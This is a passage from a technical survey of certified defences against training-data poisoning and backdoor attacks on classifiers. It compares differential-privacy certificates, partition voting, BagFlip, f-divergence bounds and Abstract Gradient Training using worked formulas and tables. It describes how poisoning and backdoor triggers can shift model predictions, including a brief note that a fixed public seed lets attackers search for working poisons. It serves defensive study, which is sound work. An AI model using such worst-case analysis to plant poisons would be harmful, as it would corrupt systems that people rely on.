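In the theorem for images, the smallest possible share was $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$, where $\delta$ is the change to the image. The two formulas are the same result, because adding Gaussian noise to an image is a private algorithm whose dataset is the image, and changing the image by $\delta$ gives $\mu = \|\delta\|_2/\sigma$. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* re-proves Cohen and colleagues' radius this way.

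An attacker who replaces $k$ examples can be treated as replacing them one at a time. Dong and colleagues prove that $\mu$-Gaussian privacy for one record implies $k\mu$-Gaussian privacy for a group of $k$, a property called group privacy. With two classes, the label is therefore safe while $k\mu < \Phi^{-1}(p)$. With more classes, the condition is

$$k < \frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)}{2\mu}.$$

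The table shows the smallest share that a label with 99% of the votes can keep in the two-class case.

| Examples replaced | $\mu = 1$ | $\mu = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 91% | 97% |
| 2 | 63% | 91% |
| 3 | 25% | 80% |
| 4 | 5% | 63% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 43% |

The certified radius is 2 at $\mu = 1$ and 4 at $\mu = 0.5$.

The formula also limits how much one training example can affect the vote when the label would not change. Replacing one example can move a vote share by at most $2\Phi(\mu/2)-1$, which is 38 percentage points at $\mu = 1$ and 20 at $\mu = 0.5$. These limits apply to nearly even votes. Bagging with 500 CIFAR-10 images per model had a limit of 1 percentage point, and matching that would require $\mu$ of about 0.025.

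A published $\varepsilon$ can greatly understate this protection. At $\mu = 1$, the guarantee $(\varepsilon, \delta) = (4.4, 0.00001)$ allows the opposing vote share to rise from 1% to as much as 81% after one replacement, which is too high to certify the label. The pair $(1, 0.127)$ caps the share at 15%, and the full curve caps it at 9%. Privacy reports usually use a tiny $\delta$, which suits their purpose but is a poor choice for certifying labels.

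### From expected cost to single predictions

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, studied an attacker who wants to reduce some objective, such as the distance between the trained weights and weights the attacker prefers, averaged over the randomness of training. If the objective is never negative and training is $\varepsilon$-private with $\delta = 0$, changing $k$ examples can't reduce its average from $J$ to below $e^{-k\varepsilon}J$.

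The proof uses the probability that the cost exceeds a given threshold. Each changed example can reduce this probability by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The expected cost is the integral of these probabilities over all thresholds, so it can't fall by a larger factor. Reducing the expected cost by a factor of $\tau$ therefore takes at least $\ln(\tau)/\varepsilon$ changes. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attacker needs at least 7 changes to halve it and 24 to reduce it tenfold. If $\delta$ is positive, the guarantee is weaker, and a finite number of changes may reduce the expected cost to zero.

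Ma and colleagues also attacked two kinds of private learner, one that adds noise to the training objective and one that adds noise to the finished model. The attacks succeeded once they could alter enough examples, but they did less damage than the theoretical bound allows. The bound may be loose, or better attacks may exist.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023) describe *Enhancing the Antidote* as the first work to use differential privacy to certify individual predictions, but a simple certificate of this kind already follows from Ma and colleagues' theorem. Let the cost be $-1$ if the model mislabels $x$ and 0 otherwise. Under the theorem's version for negative costs, $k$ changes can raise the share of wrong labels from $1-p$ to at most $e^{k\varepsilon}(1-p)$. With $p = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the correct label keeps its majority after 3 changes.

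Liu and colleagues' main advance was making such certificates practical for neural networks trained with DP-SGD. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they trained 1,000 small networks on the full training set and counted their votes on each test image. For CIFAR-10, they trained 500 networks on subsets of 10,000 images. They then computed confidence bounds for the top two vote shares and searched for the largest number of changes to the training data that could not reverse the order of the two.

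They measured privacy with the Rényi divergence, the family of measures that Li and colleagues had used for images. If the divergence of order $\alpha$ between the two distributions over trained models is at most $\varepsilon$, the leader's share after the attack is at least

$$e^{-\varepsilon}\,p_A^{\alpha/(\alpha-1)},$$

and the runner-up's is at most $(e^{\varepsilon}p_B)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$. This certified more than a single $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ pair did. They also tried averaging the networks' confidence scores instead of counting votes. Averaging gave larger radii for very confident predictions, while voting worked better for moderately confident ones.

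On Fashion-MNIST, Liu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 52.21% against 80 additions or removals, compared with at most 27.23% for the earlier methods they tested. A replacement counts as two changes here, so this radius covers 40 replacements.

### The missing term

The result for 80 changes relies on a flawed step. Liu and colleagues calculated the probability that a batch contains at least one of the $r$ changed examples, which is $1-(1-q)^r$ if each example enters with probability $q$. They then treated the whole group as a single example sampled at this higher rate. But a batch can contain several changed examples, which together can shift the sum of the gradients by several times the clipping limit. Saxena and colleagues identify this error in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*.

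If 80 of the 60,000 training examples are changed and each batch holds about 128, roughly 16% of batches contain at least one changed example, but only 1.3% contain two or more. The true radii may therefore not be much smaller than the reported ones. Still, the proof has to cover every batch, so the 52.21% figure is no longer proven.

Saxena and colleagues' simplest correction keeps the sampling rate but divides the noise level by $r$. This is valid but very conservative, because it treats every affected batch as if it contained all $r$ changed examples.

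### Counting additions and removals

Their main method is more precise because it tracks how many changed examples enter a batch together. Each example enters a batch independently with probability $\gamma$, and the noise on the sum of the clipped gradients has standard deviation $\sigma C$. Suppose the attacker removes $r_-$ examples and adds $r_+$. In the worst case, each removed example would have moved the sum by $C$ in one direction, and each added example moves it by $C$ in the opposite direction.

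Let $I$ be the number of removed examples that would have been in the batch, and $J$ the number of added examples that enter it. Both are binomial with success probability $\gamma$, with $r_-$ trials for $I$ and $r_+$ for $J$. Let $Z$ be drawn from the standard normal distribution. Measured in units of $C$, one step on the original data behaves like $I+\sigma Z$, whose distribution we call $P$, and one step on the altered data behaves like $-J+\sigma Z$, whose distribution we call $Q$.

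The logarithm of the likelihood ratio between $P$ and $Q$ is a random quantity, and its values from successive steps add up. A computer can therefore find its distribution over the whole training run by repeated convolution, the standard operation for adding independent random quantities. The result is an upper limit on $\delta$ for every $\varepsilon$. After the attack, the leader's vote share is at least

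$$\max_{\varepsilon}\ e^{-\varepsilon}\left(p_A-\delta(\varepsilon)\right),$$

and the rival's share is at most $1-\max_{\varepsilon}e^{-\varepsilon}(1-p_B-\delta(\varepsilon))$. Here $\varepsilon$ may also be negative. The label is safe if the first number is larger than the second.

To certify a radius $R$, the method checks every division of $R$ changes into additions and removals. For $R = 3$ there are four cases, from three additions to three removals. Checking them separately gives larger certificates than using one privacy curve for all of them, because a shared curve has to use the worst case at each $\varepsilon$, and different cases can be worst at different values of $\varepsilon$. Any single attack falls under only one case, so the shared curve assumes a stronger attack than any that is possible.

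Saxena and colleagues prove that the certificate is tight when DP-SGD is treated as a black box, so a larger radius would require information about the particular model or data. The analysis is conservative in one respect, because it assumes an observer who sees the noisy update from every step, while the networks vote using only their final weights.

### Comparison with voting over parts of the data

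Saxena and colleagues compared DP-SGD with Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA). For DPA, they split CIFAR-10 into 100 parts and MNIST into 100 to 200. Both methods started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. They claim an improvement over the Rényi analysis of DP-SGD, but they don't claim that DP-SGD is generally better than DPA.

The formulas show when each method has the advantage. For CIFAR-10, Saxena and colleagues used $\sigma = 3$, batches of about 128 and 8 passes over the data, or 3,125 steps. They found that with settings like these, a sampled step behaves almost like a plain Gaussian step with standard deviation $\sigma/\gamma$. Adding or removing one example then gives $\mu \approx \gamma\sqrt T/\sigma \approx 0.048$ for the whole run. The table uses this approximation for two classes and resolves ties in favor of the leading class.

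| Leader's vote share | Additions or removals certified, DPA with 100 parts | Additions or removals certified, DP-SGD (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 5 |
| 80% | 30 | 17 |
| 90% | 40 | 26 |
| 99% | 49 | 48 |

For the same vote share, DPA certifies more in every row. With DPA, each change lowers the leader's share by at most 1 percentage point. With DP-SGD, a change can lower it by 1.9 points when the vote is even, but only by about 0.1 points when the leader has 99%. DP-SGD therefore needs nearly unanimous votes to give comparable certificates.

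With noisy training, the votes may be closer to unanimous than DPA's, because each network trains on all 50,000 images while a DPA model trains on about 500. But the noise itself reduces agreement. Which method certifies more images therefore depends on how well networks can learn despite the noise, which the privacy analysis can't determine.

With DP-SGD, the vote shares also have to be estimated by sampling. If 1,000 networks vote unanimously, the lower confidence bound on the vote share at an error probability of 0.001 is 99.3%, which limits the radius to about 51 in this setting. Training them would take 8,000 passes over the full dataset. DPA trains only 100 networks, each on a hundredth of the data, and counts their votes exactly.

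Saxena and colleagues argue that the extra computation for DP-SGD is manageable because certification happens offline and many processors can share the work. Liu and colleagues expect people to use their method directly only in systems that are particularly sensitive to attack.

### One private model has no certified label

The label certificate applies to the majority vote over many training runs. A developer who trains a single network with DP-SGD and releases it has only one draw from the distribution of runs, and the certificate does not guarantee that this network labels $x$ correctly. Suppose 99% of runs would label $x$ correctly and $\mu = 1$. Replacing one training example can then raise the chance that the released network mislabels $x$ from 1% to 9%.

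A developer who trains only one network doesn't know the vote share either. Without it, $\mu = 1$ guarantees only that replacing one training example changes each label's probability by at most 38 percentage points.

Ma and colleagues list as an advantage of their defence that it needs randomness only in training, not in prediction. This holds for their guarantee, which concerns the expected cost over training runs. Liu and colleagues also define a weaker certificate, under which a prediction is robust with at least a stated probability over the randomness of training.

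Voting also weakens the privacy guarantee, because someone who can inspect all 1,000 networks learns more than they would from one. The combined $\mu$ is $\sqrt{1{,}000} \approx 32$ times larger than the $\mu$ of a single training run, and in the CIFAR-10 example it rises from 0.048 to about 1.5. The certificate still uses the $\mu$ of a single run, however many networks vote.

Both guarantees require the noise to be unpredictable. Ma and colleagues assume the attacker knows the training data, the algorithm and the distribution of the noise, but not the random draws. If a developer fixes and publishes the random seed in advance, training becomes a deterministic function of the data. The attacker can then try poisoned examples until one works with that seed.

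### What the noise costs in accuracy

In Saxena and colleagues' setup, the noise is much larger than the averaged gradient it is added to. It has a standard deviation of $3/128 \approx 0.023$ for each weight, and ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so the noise vector has a length of about 78. The average of the clipped gradients has a length of at most about 1. Training is still possible because the gradients tend to point in similar directions from step to step, while the noise partly cancels out.

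Larger batches reduce the noise in the average, but each example then enters a larger share of the batches. For $E$ passes over the data, the factor $m\sqrt T/n$ in Dong and colleagues' formula equals $\sqrt{Em/n}$. Doubling the batch size $m$ halves the noise in each average and raises $\mu$ by about 41%.

More data helps without this drawback. If the batch size, noise and number of passes stay the same, using 100 times as many examples reduces $\mu$ tenfold. According to Dong and colleagues, AlexNet, an early image network, was trained with about 90 passes over 1.2 million images in batches of 128. Adding noise with $\sigma = 1$ to that procedure would give $\mu \approx 0.17$, enough to certify a 99% vote between two classes against 13 replacements. But this calculation doesn't show whether the network would still learn to classify images well.

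Saxena and colleagues used several techniques to limit the loss of accuracy. They started from a network trained on ImageNet so that the noisy steps didn't have to teach it basic visual features. As a result, the certificate covers only the later training data. They also used 50 randomly altered versions of each image, and they froze the network's batch normalization, which normally rescales internal values using averages over the batch. Otherwise, one example could change the gradients of all the others, and clipping would no longer limit its influence. Freezing it gave much better accuracy than the usual private alternative, which computes the averages within each example.

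In Liu and colleagues' experiments, more noise produced larger certified radii but lower accuracy on clean data, and harder datasets tolerated less noise. Their main comparisons used $\sigma = 3$ for the small networks but only 0.2 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. At 0.2, an example that enters a batch can shift the noisy sum by five standard deviations, so the noise hides almost none of its effect. Most of the protection must therefore come from the chance that the example is left out of training, as in bagging.

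## Certificates when training data and test input both change

A backdoor attack changes both the training data and the test input. A certificate against changes to the training data holds only for the original test input, and a certificate against changes to the test input holds only for the model trained on the original data. When both change, neither certificate applies, even if each change lies within its own certified radius.

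Suppose a developer splits the data into 100 parts, trains one model on each, and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the test input before each model classifies it. Over all models and noise draws, 80% of the votes are for "dog" and 20% for "cat". "Dog" keeps at least 60% of the votes if an attacker only changes 20 parts of the data, and at least 63% if the attacker only shifts the test input by $\sigma/2$. An attacker who does both can reduce its share to 45.5%, which changes the label.

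In the worst case, poisoning corrupts 20 models that had always voted "dog". The other 80 models gave "dog" only 75% of their votes, so their majority is easier to overturn. Shifting the test input can reduce this share to 56.9%, which is only 45.5% of the votes from all 100 models.

A joint certificate treats the dataset and the test input as a pair, with noise added to both, and guarantees that the altered pair gets the same label as the clean pair. Weber and colleagues' guarantee instead compares clean and poisoned training data, with the pattern present in the test input in both cases.

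### BagFlip

Wang, Cao and colleagues had already added noise to both the training set and the test image, but every noisy dataset still contained every poisoned example, and they could certify only two changed entries. *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) was the first to combine such noise with subsampling. Each model trains on $k$ examples drawn with replacement. The method randomly replaces some features and labels in this subsample, and some features of the test input, with other values from a fixed set.

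Subsampling limits how many poisoned examples each model trains on, and noise partly hides the changes to those examples. Suppose an attacker poisons 600 of 60,000 black-and-white images and each model trains on 100. About 63% of the subsamples contain a poisoned image, so with plain bagging the attack could shift a vote share by up to 63 percentage points. If the attacker changes only one pixel per image and the noise flips each pixel with probability 0.3, the vote share among models trained on a subsample with one or two poisoned images can shift by at most 40 points, and with three by at most 57. Averaged over all subsamples, the limit is 27 points.

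If a subsample contains $c$ poisoned examples with $s$ altered entries each, and the attacker's pattern alters $t$ entries of the test input, the total number of altered entries is $cs+t$. The likelihood ratios depend only on this total, which keeps the calculation manageable.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on images and malware detection. They report that it does at least as well as earlier certificates against poisoning alone and better against backdoors.

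BagFlip counts how many entries change and ignores the size of each change. If an attacker brightens every pixel by one level, every entry has changed, and BagFlip can't certify more than plain bagging. BagFlip also requires features and labels to have the same number of possible values and the same noise, so it can't certify against changed labels when the pixels are black-and-white and there are ten digit classes.

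### Combining privacy profiles

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (May 2026) gives a method for combining different kinds of randomness. It describes each random step by its privacy profile, the curve that gives the smallest valid $\delta$ for every $\varepsilon$:

$$\delta(\varepsilon) = \sup_{P,Q}\int \max\left(P(z)-e^{\varepsilon}Q(z),\,0\right)dz.$$

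Here $P$ and $Q$ are the step's output distributions before and after an alteration, and the supremum covers all permitted alterations.

The profile contains the same information as the trade-off function between false alarms and misses. Trade-off functions have a simple rule for combining Gaussian steps, but usually no formula for combining steps of different kinds. With profiles, a computer can combine different kinds of steps numerically, using the same convolution that adds up the steps of DP-SGD. Saxena and colleagues use Google's privacy software, which divides the distributions into small intervals and still gives an upper bound on the combined profile.

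For Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) with $N$ parts, the calculation has an exact answer. The vote share is the probability that a randomly chosen part produces a model that votes for the label. If the attacker changes $R$ parts, the choice falls on an unchanged part with probability $1-R/N$ and reveals nothing about the attack. Otherwise, in the worst case, it reveals the attack completely, and noise on the test input can't undo that. If the test-time noise has profile $\delta_b$, the combined profile is therefore

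$$\delta_c(\varepsilon) = \frac{R}{N}+\left(1-\frac{R}{N}\right)\delta_b(\varepsilon).$$

In the "dog" example, $R/N = 0.2$ and the test input moves by $\sigma/2$. The vote share after the attack is at least $e^{-\varepsilon}(p-\delta_c(\varepsilon))$. At $\varepsilon = 0$, the Gaussian profile is $\delta_b = 0.197$, so $\delta_c = 0.2 + 0.8\times 0.197 = 0.358$ and the bound is $0.8-0.358 = 0.442$. The bound is tightest at $\varepsilon = -0.21$, where $\delta_b = 0.289$ and $\delta_c = 0.431$. It is then $1.23\times(0.8-0.431) = 0.455$, the same as the direct calculation.

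The theorem counts a replacement as one change, but with Levine and Feizi's hash it can change two parts.

The formula uses only the overall vote share, so a developer who records each model's votes separately can sometimes certify more. If each of the 100 models labels 80% of its noisy copies "dog", each has a test-time radius of $0.84\sigma$, so a shift of $\sigma/2$ can't change the majority label of any uncorrupted model. If each model casts one vote for its majority label, 20 corrupted models leave "dog" ahead by 80 to 20. However, this method requires estimating 100 vote shares instead of one, and it fails if the votes within many models are nearly tied.

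### How a test-time change affects each method

Saxena and colleagues also combine test-time noise with DP-SGD. In their CIFAR-10 setting with 8 passes over the data, one added or removed example shifts the outcome by about 0.048 standard deviations. Gaussian shifts from separate sources combine by squares, so with two classes the label is safe against $k$ such changes and a test-time shift of length $\rho$ when, approximately,

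$$\sqrt{(0.048\,k)^2+(\rho/\sigma)^2} < \Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The table compares this with DPA using 100 parts. Each entry gives the number of additions or removals that DPA certifies, followed by the approximate number for DP-SGD.

| Leader's vote share | Test input unchanged | Test input shifted by $\sigma/2$ | Test input shifted by $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30 / 17 | 14 / 14 | none |
| 90% | 40 / 26 | 30 / 24 | 13 / 16 |
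| 99% | 49 / 48 | 46 / 47 | 42 / 44 |

DPA's advantage over DP-SGD shrinks when the test input also changes. At a 90% vote share, shifting the test input by $\sigma$ reduces DPA's certified radius by two thirds and DP-SGD's by less than half, leaving DP-SGD with the slightly larger radius.

Saxena and colleagues compared DPA using 100 parts with 10 passes of DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, and DPA using 100 and 130 parts with 8 passes of DP-SGD on MNIST. They added noise to the training images for the DPA models too, so that the models could handle noise at test time. They report certified accuracy only as curves.

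The analysis also covers an attacker who can only make small changes to training images. Adding Gaussian noise to those images makes the distributions of the original and altered versions overlap, which multiplies DP-SGD's privacy profile by the total variation distance between them. For one MNIST image changed by 0.2 under noise with standard deviation 0.2, this factor is 0.38. For ten images each changed by the same amount, the combined change is $\sqrt{10}$ times as long and the factor rises to 0.89. The theorem's wording leaves unclear whether the length of the change is measured for one image or for all of them together, but the proof needs the combined length.

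### Four limits on the attacker

In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (October 2026), Evan Rose and Alina Oprea extend BagFlip's approach to other kinds of noise. They set separate limits on the number of replaced examples, the change to each example's features, the change to its label and the change to the test input. A developer can then map which combinations of these changes are safe for a given prediction instead of reporting one radius. They assume the attacker can't add or remove examples.

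Bagging can produce $n^k$ different lists of examples, each with its own distribution of noisy datasets, so the likelihood ratio between two mixtures of these distributions has no simple form. Rose and Oprea instead bound f-divergences, which average a convex function of the likelihood ratio. These include total variation distance and the hockey-stick divergences that define privacy profiles.

Their argument pairs each list drawn from the original data with the same list drawn from the altered data. The divergence between the two mixtures is at most the average divergence over the pairs. For a given attack budget, the largest possible divergence for a pair depends only on $s$, the number of poisoned examples on the list, so the $n^k$ pairs fall into $k+1$ groups. For Gaussian noise, if the attacker replaces $m$ examples, moves each one's features by at most $\epsilon_f$ and moves the test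 input by at most $\epsilon_t$, the bound is

$$\sum_{s=0}^{k}\binom{k}{s}\left(\frac mn\right)^s\left(1-\frac mn\right)^{k-s}\,D\left(\frac{\sqrt{s\,\epsilon_f^2+\epsilon_t^2}}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $D(r)$ is the divergence between two Gaussians whose centres are $r$ standard deviations apart. For the total variation distance, $D(r) = 2\Phi(r/2)-1$. Even the term for $s=0$ is positive when the test input changes, because that change reaches every model.

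Averaging over pairs treats each model as if it were also given its examples' positions in the dataset. Without noise, this does not weaken the bound if all the records are different, because the positions can be determined from the examples, and the bound equals the exact bagging certificate of Jia and colleagues. With noise, the models may be more robust than the certificate shows. Rose and Oprea prove that BagFlip's certificate makes the same assumption and that their own certificate equals it in BagFlip's setting. They also derive the DPA formula above and give conditions under which it is exact.

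| Method | Training changes covered | Test changes covered | Best possible from the vote shares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagFlip | Replacements, with a limit on altered entries | Number of altered entries | Not necessarily |
| DPA with test noise | Any additions or removals; a replacement may count twice | $\ell_2$ length for Gaussian noise | Yes, for a given number of changed parts |
| DP-SGD with test noise | Any additions or removals | $\ell_2$ length | Yes, treating DP-SGD as a black box |
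| Rose and Oprea | Replacements, with separate limits on features and labels | Several distances, depending on the noise | Without noise, yes; with noise, not necessarily |

### Certified accuracy against backdoors

Rose and Oprea tested backdoor certificates on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a two-class version of each, training 10,000 models for the MNIST tasks and 1,000 for the CIFAR-10 tasks. On the digits 1 and 7, with changes of length 1, RAB's certificates became trivial when more than 0.5% of the training set was poisoned. Rose and Oprea's method certified more than 45% of test images when 2% of the training set, or about 260 images, was poisoned.

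Bagging explains most of the difference. Without it, every model trains on all 260 poisoned images, which together can move the dataset by up to $\sqrt{260}\approx 16$. With bagging, each model trains on 100 images, of which two are poisoned on average, so the typical movement is about 1.4. The noise can therefore be more than ten times weaker.

Still, 45% is low for a two-class task, where always giving the same answer would score about 50%. With $\sigma=1$, the formula certifies a label against 2% poisoning only if the label receives about 95% of the votes, and for many images the vote share is lower than that.

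### What a limit on each change is worth

Many attackers can replace an example with anything they like, but a limit on the change to each example is more realistic if the attacker must alter existing images unnoticed. The table shows how much such a limit improves the certificate for MNIST with 100 images per model, Gaussian noise of $\sigma=0.5$ and no change to labels or the test input. The last column assumes two classes and a vote share of 90%.

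| Largest change to each image | Most that one image can move a vote share | Share of training images the attacker may change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 percentage points | 1.9% |
| 1 | 0.11 percentage points | 0.77% |
| 2 | 0.16 percentage points | 0.54% |
| Unlimited | 0.17 percentage points | 0.51% |

A limit of 0.5 nearly quadruples the number of images the attacker may change, while a limit of 2 barely increases it. Rose and Oprea found the same pattern on MNIST, where the certified radius was much larger at a limit of 1 than for arbitrary changes, but nearly the same at a limit of 2.

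Adding noise also lowers the vote shares, and plain bagging was always more accurate on unattacked data. If large changes are possible, Rose and Oprea recommend bagging without feature noise. They also say they don't yet understand well how to balance subsampling against noise.

The type of noise matters less. The experiments compared Gaussian, uniform and Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise. Uniform noise was competitive only when the attack budget limited the sum of the pixel changes and the attacker poisoned less than about 1.2% of the data. Under the same kind of budget, Laplace noise narrowly beat Gaussian noise once poisoning reached 1.5%.

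Allowing the attacker to change labels removes much of the benefit. With ten classes and label noise that keeps the true label 90% of the time, changing a label can still move a model's votes by 89 percentage points. Telling the digits 1 and 7 apart is easy enough to tolerate heavy noise on both images and labels, and certificates for that task covered changes to as much as 3.5% of the training set.

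A small limit on the length of a change also doesn't cover every change that people would overlook. On CIFAR-10, changing every pixel value in an image by eight brightness levels out of 255 is a change of Euclidean length about 1.7. With noise of standard deviation 0.35, as in one of Rose and Oprea's experiments, the total variation distance between the original and altered versions of the image is 0.99. The certificate is therefore almost the same as if the attacker could replace the whole image.

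## Bounding the trained weights directly

Smoothing and voting certify the combined answer of many models, so we can infer little from them about one ordinary network. Another approach is to compute, for a single training run, a set that contains every list of weights the run could have produced under the permitted changes to the data. If every list in this set gives a test input the same label, no permitted change can alter that prediction.

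*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method of the same name (AGT) that bounds the trained weights for any gradient-based training. Exact answers exist only for very small models, or for networks so wide that a known formula describes their training.

### One step of Abstract Gradient Training

In its fastest form, AGT stores one interval for each weight. At the start, each interval contains only the weight's starting value. If an attacker may replace $n$ of the $b$ examples in a batch, each training step works as follows:

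1. For every example, find a lower and an upper bound on its gradient that hold for all weights in the current intervals. This takes interval arithmetic through the whole network, forwards and backwards.
2. Clip every coordinate of the gradient to lie between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$.
3. Find the largest possible average gradient $G_U$ by dropping the $n$ smallest upper bounds, adding $n\kappa$ for the attacker's examples and dividing by $b$. Find the smallest possible average $G_L$ in the mirror-image way.
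4. Replace each weight's interval $[\theta_L, \theta_U]$ with $[\theta_L - sG_U,\ \theta_U - sG_L]$, where $s$ is the learning rate.

As in DP-SGD, clipping limits how much a replaced example can contribute, but AGT adds no noise. If the attacker can only remove examples, AGT needs no clipping, because every remaining gradient comes from known data. Training with AGT typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

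In a simple example, the model has a single weight $\theta$ and gives an input $x$ the score $\theta x$. Training minimizes half the squared difference between the score and a target $y$. The five training examples all have $x = 1$, and their targets are 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, so each example's gradient is $\theta - y$. The weight starts at 0, with $\kappa = 1$ and $s = 0.1$, and the attacker may replace one example with anything.

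The first gradients are −0.8, −0.6, −0.5, −0.3 and 0.2. Their average is −0.4, so ordinary training moves the weight to 0.04. The attacker can raise the average most by replacing the first example with one whose clipped gradient is 1, which gives $(-0.6-0.5-0.3+0.2+1)/5 = -0.04$. Replacing the last example with one whose clipped gradient is −1 gives the lowest average, −0.64. After one step, the weight therefore lies between 0.004 and 0.064. The table continues the calculation, using all five examples at every step.

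| Steps | Weight without an attack | AGT's interval | Range an attacker can really reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.004 to 0.064 | 0.004 to 0.064 |
| 2 | 0.076 | 0.003 to 0.128 | 0.008 to 0.123 |
| 3 | 0.108 | −0.003 to 0.191 | 0.011 to 0.177 |
| 10 | 0.261 | −0.194 to 0.675 | 0.028 to 0.452 |

Suppose the sign of the score determines the label. No replacement can make the weight negative, so none can change the label for $x = 1$. AGT proves this only for the first two steps, because its interval includes negative weights from the third step on.

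The interval grows too fast because AGT doesn't track which weight produced which gradient. In real training, a high weight has a high gradient, which pulls the weight back down. AGT combines the highest weight with the lowest gradient, so errors build up instead of shrinking.

AGT's bounds are looser for larger models for two further reasons. AGT may use a different worst-case example for each weight, although a real attacker has to choose the same one for all of them. It also allows $n$ changed examples in every batch, so with 2 million records in batches of 10,000, a certificate against one changed example has to allow for one in each of about 205 batches.

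### Poisoning, deletion and privacy

To certify a prediction against poisoning, AGT runs the test input through the network with the final weight intervals. The predicted label is safe if its lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every other label. For a backdoor attack, AGT represents the input as an interval too. The weight intervals don't depend on the test input, so the same training run can be used for every test input.

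To handle deletion requests, a developer can run AGT with up to $n$ removed examples. A certified prediction would stay the same if the developer retrained the model without any $n$ of its training examples. Sosnin and colleagues suggest that such a system could stay online without retraining until it has received $n$ requests. But the certificate covers only the predicted label, and the deleted examples still influence the weights and confidence scores.

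The third use is private prediction, in which the developer keeps the model secret and adds enough noise to each answer to hide the effect of one training example. With two classes the output is 0 or 1, so one example can change it by at most 1. For a privacy parameter of $\varepsilon = 2$, the usual method adds noise that makes the answer wrong 18% of the time. If AGT shows that a prediction stays the same after $n'$ training examples are replaced, the method of Sosnin and colleagues reduces the assumed effect from 1 to $e^{-\beta n'}$, where $\beta$ is at most $\varepsilon/6$. With $n' = 15$ and $\beta = \varepsilon/6$, the assumed effect is 0.007, and the error rate falls to about 1.3%.

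The amount of noise can itself reveal something about the data, so the standard proof requires the noise level to change by a factor of at most $e^{\beta}$ between neighbouring datasets. Sosnin and colleagues state that any upper bound on the exact quantity is enough, but AGT might certify 15 replacements for one dataset and none for its neighbour, which could change the noise level by more than this factor.

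### What AGT has certified

The guarantees assume that the starting weights, the order of the examples and settings such as the learning rate stay fixed, and that a replacement example takes the original's place in its batch. The table lists the main poisoning experiments.

| Data | Part of the model trained with AGT | Change to the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use, 2 million records | Whole network, one hidden layer of 50 units | Small changes to as many as all 10,000 examples in a batch | Bounds on the prediction error remained informative |
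| MNIST, 60,000 images | Linear model on 32 features | Flipped labels | Better than label noise for few flips, worse than voting throughout |
| Retinal scans | Last part of a small image network | Flipped labels | Certified accuracy stayed above that of the model before this training up to about 600 flips per batch of 6,000 |
| Road images with 39,600 numbers each | Dense layers of PilotNet, a steering network already trained on other videos | Small changes to 300 labels | Bounds on the steering angle |

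These runs were short, and the MNIST model took just three steps, each using the full dataset. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often need large batches or few passes over the data, and that guarantees weaken as networks get wider or deeper. For the retinal scans, a backdoor pattern that changed each pixel by 0.009 at test time reduced certified accuracy below 50%, even with clean training data.

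### Exact certification

Mixed-integer programming, a form of optimization in which some variables must be whole numbers, can replace interval arithmetic. For each training example, a 0-or-1 variable records whether the attacker changed it, and other variables record whether each unit in the network is active. Sosnin and colleagues compared the approaches on 128 points in two classes, using a model with 10 weights, 14 training steps and one flipped label.

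| Method | Total width of the weight intervals | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Linear approximation of the whole run | 207.7 | 157 seconds |
| Exact program for the whole run | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Retraining with each possible flip confirmed that the exact intervals were as small as possible. Some safe predictions still had no certificate, because the intervals also allow combinations of weights that no single flip produces.

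Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, closed this gap by including the test predictions in the same program. The solver tracks the most damaging attack found so far and a proven limit on the damage any attack can do. When the two are equal, the answer is exact, so for any prediction it can't certify, the solver has found an attack that changes it. If time runs out first, the proven limit is still a valid certificate.

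The models have to be tiny. All the experiments used a single linear layer and between 80 and 320 training examples. On 100 points in two classes, the solver found the exact answer within an hour only when fewer than six labels were flipped. Earlier incomplete methods had a certified accuracy of 0% in all the classification settings tested.

If the attacker can only remove one example or flip its label, a developer can get the exact answer without a solver by retraining once for each example. The program is more useful when the attacker can choose the contents of a replacement, because there are too many possible replacements to try.

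### Linear classifiers with changed labels

Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, ask how many training labels must change before some linear classifier fits the whole relabeled training set and gives a test input a chosen label. They prove that this problem is NP-complete, so a fast exact method that works on every dataset is unlikely.

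They therefore compute two bounds. For the lower bound, they split the data into parts, solve each part exactly and add the results. If one part needs at least five changes and another at least three, the whole dataset needs at least eight. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the test input with the chosen label, train a classifier and count the original examples it misclassifies.

The lower and upper bounds are often far apart. For the handwritten digits 0 and 4, with 1,404 training examples, the lower bound averages 0.03 changes and the upper bound averages 10.8. For 80,136 census records, they average 87 and 2,542. In one case, changing two labels was enough to make a linear classifier classify a 0 as a 4.

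Neither bound certifies a particular trained model. The definition requires a classifier that fits every label, but ordinary training often leaves some examples misclassified, so fewer changes than the lower bound might be enough to change a prediction. Changing the labels found for the upper bound doesn't always work. On the two digits, retraining after those changes produced the chosen label only 17% of the time.

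### Very wide networks

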